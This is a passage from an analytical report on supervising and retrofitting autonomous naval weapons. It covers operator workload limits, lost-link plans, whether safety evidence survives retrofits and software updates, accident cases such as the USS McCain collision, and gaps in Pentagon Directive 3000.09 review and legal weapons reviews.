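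The number of vehicles one person can control varies widely between experiments. Cummings and Mitchell report that people in earlier simulations controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) put the limit at 2.30 robots if the robots could plan for themselves and 1.66 if they couldn't. A navy can't apply any of these numbers to armed vessels, because the limit depends so much on the task and on how much the vehicles do alone.

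### When several vessels call at once

The formula works best when vehicles need attention one at a time. In an attack, they are likely to need it together, and an enemy can ensure this by sending boats towards all of them at once.

Suppose that all five vessels detect an approaching boat at once, that each will fire in 30 seconds unless the supervisor stops it, and that each check still takes 15 seconds. The supervisor finishes the second check just as the 30 seconds run out, and the other three vessels fire without any human check. Checking all five would take at least 75 seconds.

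More autonomy doesn't solve this problem. If better navigation software let each vessel go ten minutes without attention, the formula would allow 41 vessels per person. But if they all raised an alarm at once, the supervisor could still check only two before they fired. The number of vessels a supervisor can check depends only on the time before firing divided by the time each check takes. Against missiles, a ship's crew may have only seconds, so that number can easily be zero.

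One person can direct more vehicles by giving a single command to the whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on controlling swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots, and explains that a shared command spreads the operator's effort over many machines. A shared command works well for sending 20 boats to the same bay, but it doesn't help a supervisor decide whether 20 different contacts are fishing boats, because each contact needs its own check. An admiral who hears that one sailor can control 20 vessels should therefore ask what the sailor does for each of them.

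### When the link or the ship is lost

The vessel's computer can only infer that its link has failed when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Engineers therefore set a time limit for the signal, after which the vessel follows a plan for lost contact.

The limit is hard to choose. Brief interruptions will keep triggering the plan if the limit is five seconds, but a two-minute limit means the gun may operate for that long when nobody can stop it. In two minutes, a boat doing 40 knots would cover more than two-thirds of the gun's range.

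Once the limit has passed, the vessel has four main options.

| Response | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The vessel comes back to people who can control it | The group may have moved, and an enemy might follow the vessel to it |
| Wait | The link has time to recover | A vessel that stays in one area is easier to find, and it uses up fuel |
| Abort | The vessel makes no attack that nobody can stop | An enemy can end the mission with a jammer |
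| Continue under earlier orders | Jamming doesn't stop the mission | The orders become out of date |

An order to attack a moving target goes out of date quickly once the link fails. If an operator selects a hostile boat that can travel at 10 knots and then loses the link, the boat could be anywhere in a circle of about 120 square kilometres after 20 minutes. After an hour, the circle is nine times as large. A vessel searching for the boat must distinguish it from everything else in that area, so the software is in effect selecting the target again. An order to attack a fixed radar station stays valid for much longer, though people may arrive there after the operator last looked.

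The earlier sample order combines some of these options. The vessel returns to the group and still defends itself against missiles, but needs approval to fire at boats. Designers can leave functions running if they carry little risk to bystanders, and apply the strictest rule to the decision most likely to kill someone by mistake. Engineers can program contingency plans like this in advance, according to Cummings and Mitchell, who expect the mission to suffer if vehicles often have to use them.

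Losing the controlling ship is worse than losing the link, because the uncrewed vessel may have nobody to return to. Shephard asked in October who commands uncrewed systems after their mothership goes down. Another ship could take over if it has the right equipment, the authority to give orders and up-to-date information on what the vessels are doing. Its supervisor would also need time to understand vessels that someone else had been watching. Cummings and Mitchell recognised that switching attention in this way takes time, but could not measure that time separately.

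The surviving ship also needs spare capacity. If two supervisors on different ships each watch three vessels and one ship sinks, the other supervisor must watch six, which is more than even the ideal limit of five. To stay within the safer limit of three after losing a ship, the two could normally watch only three vessels between them. That would be expensive for a navy that adopts uncrewed vessels to save on crew. It would be cheaper to give some vessels orders to hold fire and withdraw if their supervisor's ship is lost.

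### What can help

**Training.** The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't prove that military training reduces automation bias. West Point selects its cadets, and they already knew more about AI than the public sample did. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT became widely known in between. A better test would randomly assign similar sailors to different courses and give them all the same task. It should include a very short course, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. An afternoon's introduction could do more harm than good if it mainly shows sailors what the software does well.

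**Interface design.** Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs lead people to question the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For the vessel, this suggests showing the supervisor the camera image before the software's label, or asking for the supervisor's judgment first, as the aircraft experiments did. The extra step takes seconds, so it suits slow boats better than fast missiles.

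*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, criticizes many displays for splitting information between camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which the operator then has to combine mentally. But adding more help to the screen can have drawbacks. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's display highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, and in the busy session they overlooked problems for longer than people with the automatic system. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) found a similar but milder trade-off, in which a planning assistant left the operator with less to remember but required more interactions.

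In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a robot sent each of its failures to one of two people, one on site and one remote, based on data about how well each handled different problems. This significantly reduced the time the two people needed to complete their tasks. A navy could send an alarm to whichever supervisor is free. That would help when one vessel is in trouble, but much less when all of them are, since every supervisor would be busy.

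Supervisors who rarely identify a boat themselves may lose the skill they need to correct the software. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, each additional correct answer in practice made people about one percentage point less likely to change their answer after advice from the program. The effect is small, and people who do well in practice may differ in other ways, so this only weakly supports regular drills without the software.

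Instructors can also use drills to measure how well supervisors catch the machine's errors, rather than assume that they do. They could put false classifications into a realistic exercise and count how many the supervisors catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The errors must be rare and arrive without warning, since people who expect one every few minutes will be unusually alert. Occasional failures might also prevent the complacency that Lyell and Coiera found with consistently accurate machines.

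The team in the tunnel contest found that its supervisor's workload grew substantially as its fleet grew, but small improvements to the controls then greatly reduced it. A limit on vessels per operator should therefore apply to a particular combination of vessel, software and display. Testers should set it for the worst plausible moment and measure it again when any part of that combination changes. If the supervisor has 30 seconds to veto and each check takes 15 seconds, the limit is two armed vessels per person, rather than the five that the formula gives.

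A navy that wants more vessels than that can require a supervisor to approve each attack on a boat. An overworked supervisor would then let some real attackers get closer, but the guns would not fire at boats that nobody has checked.

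## Whether safety evidence survives a retrofit

Most safety evidence covers one *configuration* (particular hardware, software and settings) within one *operating envelope* (the targets, places, conditions and tasks for which engineers designed and tested the system). For example, a limit on the number of vessels per supervisor holds only for the vessel, software and display that testers used. A retrofit changes the configuration and often the envelope too. A patrol boat may have served safely for 20 years with sailors at the helm, but that record is only partly evidence that it will be safe with a computer steering.

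Much of the old safety record is still useful after a retrofit. The hull is as sound as before, and the engine is no more likely to overheat if the computer runs it as gently as the sailors did. But engineers have to work out which parts of the record depended on something the retrofit removes.

Safety regulators use an *assurance case* for this, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. At a 2024 workshop, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what such a case should contain for robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that it should state its assumptions about the system and its surroundings. Participants also saw difficulties in giving robots tasks beyond their original safety limits. If the patrol boat's case states that "the helmsman will notice a jammed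 rudder", anyone planning to remove the helmsman can see that something else must detect the jam. But many older platforms entered service without a document that explicit.

### Faults that the crew used to correct

Suppose the boat's old autopilot turns the rudder the wrong way once in every 200 voyages, and the helmsman corrects it in time in 19 cases out of 20. The boat then has one steering accident in 4,000 voyages, so its accident record makes the steering look very reliable. If engineers replace the helmsman with software that doesn't detect the fault, accidents become 20 times as common, even though the rudder and autopilot haven't changed. Sailors seldom report a fault they correct in seconds, so the engineers may not know it exists.

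Lorry makers have the same problem. In *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, Mohan (2018) points out that manufacturers usually rely on the driver to deal with failures nobody anticipated, and that automation removes this fallback while making the vehicle more complex. Mohan worked with the Swedish lorry maker Scania on a method for extracting what engineers already know about old components, partly from the specifications of the components' fault-detection software. The method exposed design weaknesses that less systematic methods had missed, but it can't reveal faults that only drivers knew about.

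The crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* corrected many faults before its fatal collision in 2017. A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touchscreens, part of a system that would let as few as three sailors on the bridge navigate a destroyer. Miller, Rose and colleagues report in their investigation for the news organisation ProPublica that the system issued 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, mostly about the steering. The crew usually responded by restarting it. One component in this type of system malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships, so the Navy told sailors to delete some of them. Yet the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems had no report mentioning the navigation system until 2018.

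Early on 21 August, the *McCain* was in the crowded Singapore Strait. Its captain distrusted the automation and had put the steering into a backup mode. Normally, sailors at both consoles must confirm before steering passes from one to the other. Backup mode lets sailors at one console take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere can still steer if an attack destroys the bridge.

The captain told the helmsman to keep the wheel and let a sailor at the next console control the speed. During the handover, someone mistakenly transferred the steering too. When turning the wheel had no effect, the helmsman reported a loss of steering. A small line of text on each screen named the console in control, but neither sailor realised what had happened. The handover had also uncoupled the controls for the two propeller shafts. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only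 the left shaft without realising it, and the ship swung left into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. They collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the steering had worked throughout. Its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The board also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the sailors' errors more likely, according to the findings listed in the boating magazine PassageMaker. If the crew had pressed an emergency override button, they would have regained control and probably avoided the tanker.

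Although the *McCain* was not autonomous and a better-trained crew might have coped, the collision shows how a retrofit can undermine a good safety record without damaging the old machinery. The hull, engines and rudders worked as before, but their record did not cover the new way the retrofit had created for sailors to lose track of who was steering.

The captain sailed the ship in backup mode because he had grown comfortable with it during sea trials, and months of false alarms gave him little reason to change. Even thorough tests of the normal mode would have revealed little about the ship as he sailed it. The British regulators' workshop similarly held that an assurance case must cover fallback modes as well as normal operation.

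As a remedy, the Navy planned another retrofit in 2019, which would install physical throttles and simpler touchscreens on 32 existing destroyers over seven years. That was probably an improvement, but each new set of controls also needed tests with the sailors who would use it.

### Five ways to connect the software

How much evidence survives depends partly on where engineers connect the new software. Mohan, Törngren and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges in architecting fully automated driving*, compared five ways to automate heavy lorries, from putting a robot in the driver's seat to designing a new lorry. They allowed the software to reuse an old component only if the component's use still matched its original specification. The software had to send commands through the existing interfaces, with data and timing that the component's designers had allowed for.

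The rule is a good test of whether safety evidence carries over in any retrofit. Engineers broke it in 1996 with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which used guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, a value calculated from that speed became too large for the software to store, and both guidance computers shut down. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

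| How engineers add the autonomy | What it does to testing | What it does to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A robot sits in the driver's seat and works the pedals and wheel | The lorry is unchanged, but testers must show that the robot drives as well as an expert | The software receives no fault reports from the lorry, so it needs its own sensors for smoke, vibration or a flat tyre |
| Software sends electrical commands through functions a driver could use, such as cruise control | The link is simpler to test than a robot, but testers must foresee how old and new functions might interfere | Those functions switch off after a fault, and the software may have no other way to control the lorry |
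| Software bypasses the driver aids and commands the lorry's motion more directly | Much the same, though the software has finer control | The software can work the brakes and throttle itself, but learns little about the cause of a fault |
| Engineers modify the old components and spread the new software among them | Changed components need new evidence, but engineers can separate critical functions from the rest | The lorry can keep working after some faults |
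| Engineers design a new lorry | The whole vehicle needs evidence, but its designers can make the parts easy to test separately | Designers can plan the fallback from the start |

The robot preserves the most safety evidence about the lorry, but it needs the most new equipment to replace a driver's senses, and its joints and motors can fail.

The largest difference is what happens after a fault. Most driver aids are *fail-safe*, which in practice means they shut down as soon as they detect a possible fault. That makes sense when a driver can take over. A lorry without a driver has to be *fail-operational*, which means it must keep working, perhaps more slowly, until it can stop somewhere safe. Mohan and colleagues think the three kinds of add-on can hardly achieve this when the fault is in the old lorry, because the software can't get enough information about the fault or control the parts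 that could compensate for it. They conclude that the add-ons hide complexity that could make them unsuitable for full automation, and that deeper changes are unavoidable in the long run.

That conclusion comes from engineering analysis, not from building and testing the five lorries. It also concerns vehicles with no human to take over. On a retrofitted ship with sailors aboard, the autonomy can shut down and the sailors can steer, so the simpler add-ons are much easier to justify on such a ship.

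At sea, stopping isn't always safe either. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat rammed its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported the collision that August and identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water.

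A single unnamed source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. If the source is right, some of the trouble arose at the interface between two companies' products, which neither company can test fully on its own. These boats were built for uncrewed use, so designing a hull from scratch does not remove that problem.

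### What 2,995 clean trials can show

On the ladder of evidence described earlier, testers needed about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the software fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The exact number is the point at which 0.999ⁿ, the chance of a clean run at that failure rate, drops to 5%:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2, so 2,995 trials**

If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,740. For rare failures, the number of clean trials needed is close to three divided by the failure rate, and the same rule works for hours of operation. Mohan and colleagues cite US traffic statistics that show about 50,000 vehicle hours between injury crashes. To show with 95% confidence that an automated lorry has such crashes less often than that, testers would need about 150,000 hours without one, or 17 years of driving day and night. A hundred lorries could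 do it in about nine weeks if they all ran the same software throughout.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a navy can run 500 trials a month and its supplier issues an update every month. If each update cancels the earlier evidence, the navy never has more than 500 trials of the version in service. Even if none fails, the navy can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 167. Ten years of testing this way would not lower that bound.

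### How much still counts after an update

Cancelling all the evidence is too strict for many updates. If a programmer corrects the spelling in a maintenance menu, and engineers can show that the menu has no effect on steering or weapons, nearly all 2,995 trials still count. If the programmer replaces the code that tells fishing boats from attack craft, hardly any of the evidence about identification still counts. Most updates fall between these two cases.

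Isolating the parts of a system from each other can preserve more of the safety evidence. Mohan and colleagues advise keeping functions that don't affect safety independent of those that do, because otherwise both need the same strict development. A navy could then renew the evidence for one part and keep the rest. If it has shown with 95% confidence that the steering machinery fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 voyages, and the same for new navigation software, it can claim with at least 90% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 voyages involve a failure of either one. But that claim leaves out failures in the connection between them, such as a command that arrives late or in the wrong units. Testing for those requires trials of the whole vessel.

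Engineers can also run the new version on sensor recordings from old trials and compare its output with the correct answers. If it identifies all 2,995 recorded contacts correctly, that is about as good as passing the trials again, for the conditions in the recordings. This works less well for steering. If the new version turns earlier than the old one did, another boat in the trial might have reacted differently, and the recording can't show how. Engineers need a simulator or new sea trials to test what happens after the turn.

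It is harder to tell whether safety evidence still holds when machine-learning software has been retrained. With ordinary code, programmers can often trace which functions a change affects. Retraining may adjust millions of numbers, and it can change how the software handles cases other than the ones engineers meant to fix. Suppose software makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 recorded contacts, mostly by taking fishing boats for attack craft. Engineers retrain it on more pictures of fishing boats, and it then makes only 5 mistakes on the same contacts, but 3 of those are ferries that the old version identified correctly. Although the error rate has halved, a supervisor who learned to watch for mistakes about fishing boats has no reason to expect the new ones.

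Replay can also give a false result after retraining. Engineers want to train the software on its past mistakes and on their most realistic data, which often means recordings from earlier trials. The software may then pass replays of those trials because it was trained on them. A navy therefore needs to keep some recordings away from the developers. Even these lose value if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes them.

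The problem is worst with software that continues to learn in service. Its configuration changes without anyone installing an update, so testers would have no fixed version to test. A navy can avoid this by freezing the software before each deployment and releasing changes only in tested batches, but the software then improves more slowly.

### The reply that new designs start from nothing

Supporters of retrofitting can accept nearly all of this and still point out that incomplete evidence is better than none. A new design has no service record, so the evidence that survives a retrofit is an advantage. Car-industry practice partly supports them. Mohan and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, treats modifications separately from new products, and that an entirely new product generally needs more safety work.

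An existing platform gives a head start on hulls, engines and seakeeping. The converted Ghost Fleet ships, for example, began with proven commercial hulls, while DARPA's *Defiant* had to show that its new hull could cross open water. The advantage is smaller for tasks the crew used to do, and removing the crew can raise the standard that old parts have to meet. Mohan and colleagues warn that existing safety goals may need a stricter rating once nobody is there to compensate for a failure. Brakes that were safe enough with a driver may then need more evidence, even if they are unchanged.

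Software that selects targets needs the same trials on an old ship as on a new one, so installing it on an existing platform saves almost no testing.

New designs rarely start entirely from scratch either. Mohan and colleagues expect even a new lorry to reuse many basic components to save money. The evidence for these components carries over on the same terms as in a retrofit, if the new vehicle uses them as their designers intended. A clean-sheet vessel also needs updates once it is in service, as *Defiant* did within about a year of its first voyage. Its designers may have made those updates easier to test by separating the parts well, but they still have to decide how much of the evidence from earlier trials applies.

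### Watching the system after it enters service

Use in service can supply much of the missing evidence. If 30 vessels running the same software each meet 20 other boats a day, they have more than 2,995 contacts in five days. But those contacts count as trials only if someone records the same details that analysts would need for ship defences, including the software version and what each boat actually was. Otherwise the fleet's record will show accidents but omit near misses, as it did for the patrol boat with the faulty autopilot.

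The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires such monitoring. The armed services must test changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, and watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more tests. This covers the main danger in this section, which is that a weapon's safety evidence can stop applying, even if the weapon is not modified, when it moves to busier waters. Whether a change needs fresh approval from senior officials is a separate matter.

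Monitoring after deployment is less certain in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its guidance on the responsible use of AI. The review draws on ten projects, whose uses include automatic target recognition. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said that monitoring would continue.

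A "don't know" answer doesn't mean "no", and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* notes that some of the projects were at an early stage. The officials answered between June and August 2025, more than a year before publication. GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Still, monitoring is difficult to add late. Developers have to decide early what the system will record, because if a vessel doesn't record its classifications, they can't be recovered afterwards.

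Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and four said their teams had not. Those four teams' systems are not necessarily safer, because the teams may not have looked hard enough for risks. Four officials also said that their projects' requirements did not reflect the department's principles for responsible AI, one of which calls for real-time monitoring.

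The Pentagon has few people to pursue the answers. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April. The working council where parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

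The office that oversees operational testing lost far more people. Under the directive, it sets the standards for testing changes to autonomous weapons and for collecting data once they are in service. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered, but a navy needs more of this work when it updates its software every month than when it tests a ship once and makes no further changes.

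## Whether review rules catch gradual change

An update can require new tests but not a new approval. Engineers may retrain the software on a drone boat, test it and install it without any senior official knowing. This is sensible for most updates, but the few that turn one kind of weapon into another are hard to identify because each may look no larger than the update before it.

The main American rules on this are in Directive 3000.09, which also contains the official definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

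### Two approvals

*Senior review* is the approval by top Pentagon officials that the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

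At the development stage, the officials look mainly at the design and test plans. Before fielding, they look for evidence and must verify, among other things, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone is watching for changes in its surroundings, data and use. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure.

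Under paragraph 1.2.c of the directive, a non-autonomous weapon modified to be autonomous needs senior review, just as a new design does. An autonomous weapon that has already passed needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that it falls outside the original approval.

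Paragraph 1.2.d then exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or platforms with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

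Apart from the one for semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions apply only to *materiel* targets, which broadly means equipment. Unarmed platforms don't need an exemption because the directive doesn't apply to them.

### One vessel, four upgrades

Suppose a navy buys a 40-metre uncrewed vessel to carry sensors and upgrades it four times over several years.

| After the upgrade, the vessel | Status under the directive | Senior review |
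|---|---|---|
| Navigates by itself, unarmed | Outside the directive | No |
| Carries missiles that a person on another ship aims and fires | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Shoots down incoming drones by itself while an operator watches | Autonomous, but exempt as defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
| Selects ships and boats to attack | Autonomous, with no exemption | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

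The senior officials never review three of the four upgrades. This is partly deliberate, since there is little reason for an under secretary to approve collision-avoidance software, and a gun that shoots at drones threatens bystanders less than a missile that searches for boats.

But by the time the officials see the vessel, the navy has already paid for its missiles, radio link, sensors and most of its software. The gun already uses a program that distinguishes hostile objects from harmless ones. The last upgrade may consist of retraining that program on pictures of boats and connecting it to the missiles. The directive requires the first approval before "formal development", which for smaller programmes begins after a preliminary design review. A software update may never have such a review, so it is unclear when the officials should first see it.

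The exemption from senior review is also broader for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. Automatic weapons on a crewed ship are exempt only if they intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, but the Department of Defense set no such condition for uncrewed vessels. A gun that fired on its own at a slow boat could therefore avoid review, even though a supervisor would have minutes to check the target, if an operator was able to stop the gun and the boat counted as materiel. The directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary and does not explain how to treat a boat with people in it.

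### Who has to notice

The military service that owns the vessel normally decides which category it belongs to. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require the service to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. The directive says the service "should" do this before development and again before fielding. If the service concludes that a weapon needs senior review, it submits the weapon to the officials. A working group from across the Pentagon can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service or agency asks.

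The organisation that wants the upgrade therefore also decides whether to refer it. This has a practical advantage, because the programme's engineers know best what an update does. But they also have a schedule to keep, and referring the vessel means two rounds of approval, each by three officials.

Regional commanders have a separate duty to make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without specific approval. This matters because a weapon can change category without any change to its equipment, as the Altius drone described earlier could.

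Just Security describes the disputed case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its maker, STM, says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which STM disputes. If the analysts are right, the change was in how one side in a civil war used the drone, and a review of the design alone would have missed it.

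A commander's staff could just as quietly move the hypothetical vessel's self-defence gun out of its exempt category. The gun is exempt because an operator supervises it. An officer might change one line in a mission file so that the plan for a lost radio link lets the gun keep firing at drones. Nobody could then stop it during jamming, and it would arguably no longer qualify for the exemption.

The navy might also give one supervisor ten vessels instead of two. Each vessel would still formally have a supervisor, but if several guns were about to fire at once, most would fire unchecked. The directive lists five features for deciding whether an approved weapon has changed substantially, and the number of vessels per supervisor is not among them.

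Orders to the missiles can also gradually become less specific. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. At first, an operator might select three boats visible on a camera. Months later, the order might be to attack a flotilla that an aircraft saw an hour ago, and later still "the boats that left this harbour last night". Each order specifies a group, but the last leaves most of the selection to the software. As Just Security notes, the Pentagon has not said how precisely an operator must define a group.

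### How much change is substantial

The directive gives no number for "substantially". The test is whether the modified weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier approval, so the result depends largely on how that approval was worded. If officials approved the vessel for "attacks on enemy warships in the open ocean", moving it into a crowded strait plainly requires a new review. If they approved it for "maritime targets", the service could argue that the approval already covers the move. The Pentagon does not publish these approvals, so outsiders can't tell how narrow they usually are.

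It also matters which version an official uses for comparison. Suppose the vessel receives an update every month, and each one enlarges the area it may patrol by 2%. Next to the previous month's version, no update looks substantial. After three years, however, the area has doubled:

**1.02³⁶ ≈ 2.04**

The directive's wording handles gradual change well because it compares a modified weapon with the one officials approved, not with the latest version. But somebody has to keep the original description and check each modification against it. An office that compared the vessel only with last month's file would never see a reason to refer it for review.

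Different kinds of change can also add up. Suppose the officials approved the vessel to attack large warships far from land. The navy then adds armed patrol boats to the vessel's target list because the enemy has begun using them. It moves the patrol area closer to the coast, where those boats operate, retrains the software to recognise them, and lets the vessel stay out longer. An officer could defend each decision, but together they produce a weapon very different from the ship defences with the long safety record, one that picks out small boats in busy water.

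Even careful officials will miss some changes. If each monthly update has a 1% chance of containing a substantial change that the office overlooks, the chance of at least one such mistake in three years is about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶). A service could reduce this risk by setting numerical limits in the original approval, for example on the patrol area, the types of target and the number of vessels per supervisor. A clerk could then see when a vessel had passed a limit without judging whether the change was substantial. The service would still miss changes that nobody thought to measure.

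### What the lawyers review

A *legal weapons review* is a state's check that it can lawfully use a new weapon. The best-known obligation to carry one out is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own procedure and does not have to publish the result. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to review weapons regularly.

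A legal review of a weapon is narrower than a safety assessment. For an ordinary missile, lawyers mainly check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether a user can direct it at a military target. A missile that passes can still kill civilians unlawfully if a commander aims it at the wrong place, but the legal rules for planning attacks cover that.

That division works less well once software selects the target. The code that tells a fishing boat from an attack craft then does part of the commander's job, so the lawyers need to know how often it is wrong, and in which waters. A new version of the code might cause the same missile on the same vessel to fail a review it had passed before.

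The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. The Pentagon has required legal reviews under its own rules since 1974, three years before the treaty. Directive 3000.09 extends them to the "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and weapons exempt from senior review still need a legal review. Lawyers should therefore review the vessel when it receives missiles and again when it receives the automatic gun, although senior officials review neither upgrade.

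Article 36 does not define "new". In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC counts as new any existing weapon that a state modifies in a way that alters its function, as well as any weapon that changes after passing a review. Software that lets a missile launcher choose targets would alter its function, so the modified launcher would count as new.

Retraining is harder to classify. If engineers retrain software that identifies attack craft and it starts to mistake ferries for them, its function is the same, but its errors could now kill people on ferries. A lawyer who asks only whether the function is new would let the update through, but might not if they also asked for the new error figures.

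It is also unclear whether the unarmed vessel needs legal review. "Means of warfare" is broader than "weapon" and could include a sensor platform that finds targets for other ships. On that reading, lawyers would have to review the vessel before anyone put a missile on it.

### The British approach

Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, so Article 36 is legally binding there. Lawyers at a defence ministry centre in Shrivenham carry out the reviews, starting early in a weapon's development and reviewing it again at later stages of procurement. The ministry's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence adds a general standard that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement".

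That standard would apply to both the invented vessel's automatic gun and its missiles that choose their own targets, whereas the American directive treats the two very differently. A general standard gives a programme less reason to design an upgrade that only just qualifies for an exemption. But "context-appropriate" is no more precise than "substantially differ", and the American rules at least name the officials who must approve the most autonomous weapons.

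The two systems also differ in how easily a government can change them. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time, whereas Britain would have to leave the treaty to end its obligation under Article 36. Britain must therefore keep reviewing weapons while it remains in the treaty, but outsiders have little way to judge how thorough the reviews are because they are confidential.

### New instructions in 2026

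The US targeting manual of April 2026 anticipates AI initiating actions while people monitor it, but the manual did not change any weapon. According to NDTV, it also says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying too much on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon has not released the manual to the public.

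A new manual does not trigger senior review, because it is not a weapon. But officers use such manuals to plan operations. If a future edition treats human monitoring as normal, commanders whose weapons can work in either mode may begin to have a human monitor the weapon (on the loop) instead of authorizing each attack (in the loop). The directive would require approval for many of those uses, and the commanders themselves would be responsible for noticing when it did.

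President Trump ordered a revision of the directive itself on 5 June (date from the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for annual reviews of the directive. The Pentagon had published no revision by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it.

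The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The second requirement would help with gradual change, since a navy can't judge an update that its supplier installed without telling it. However, someone still has to decide which changes are material.

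Small Wars Journal (2026) observed that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would provide it. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the new directive would protect Americans from harm by autonomous weapons. He expected the directive to increase the risk to civilians. Its effect on that risk will depend on a text that nobody outside the government has seen. Annual reviews could close gaps such as the one for slow boats, or they could loosen the rules a little each year.

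### Repeat reviews for anti-drone weapons

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone weapons bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

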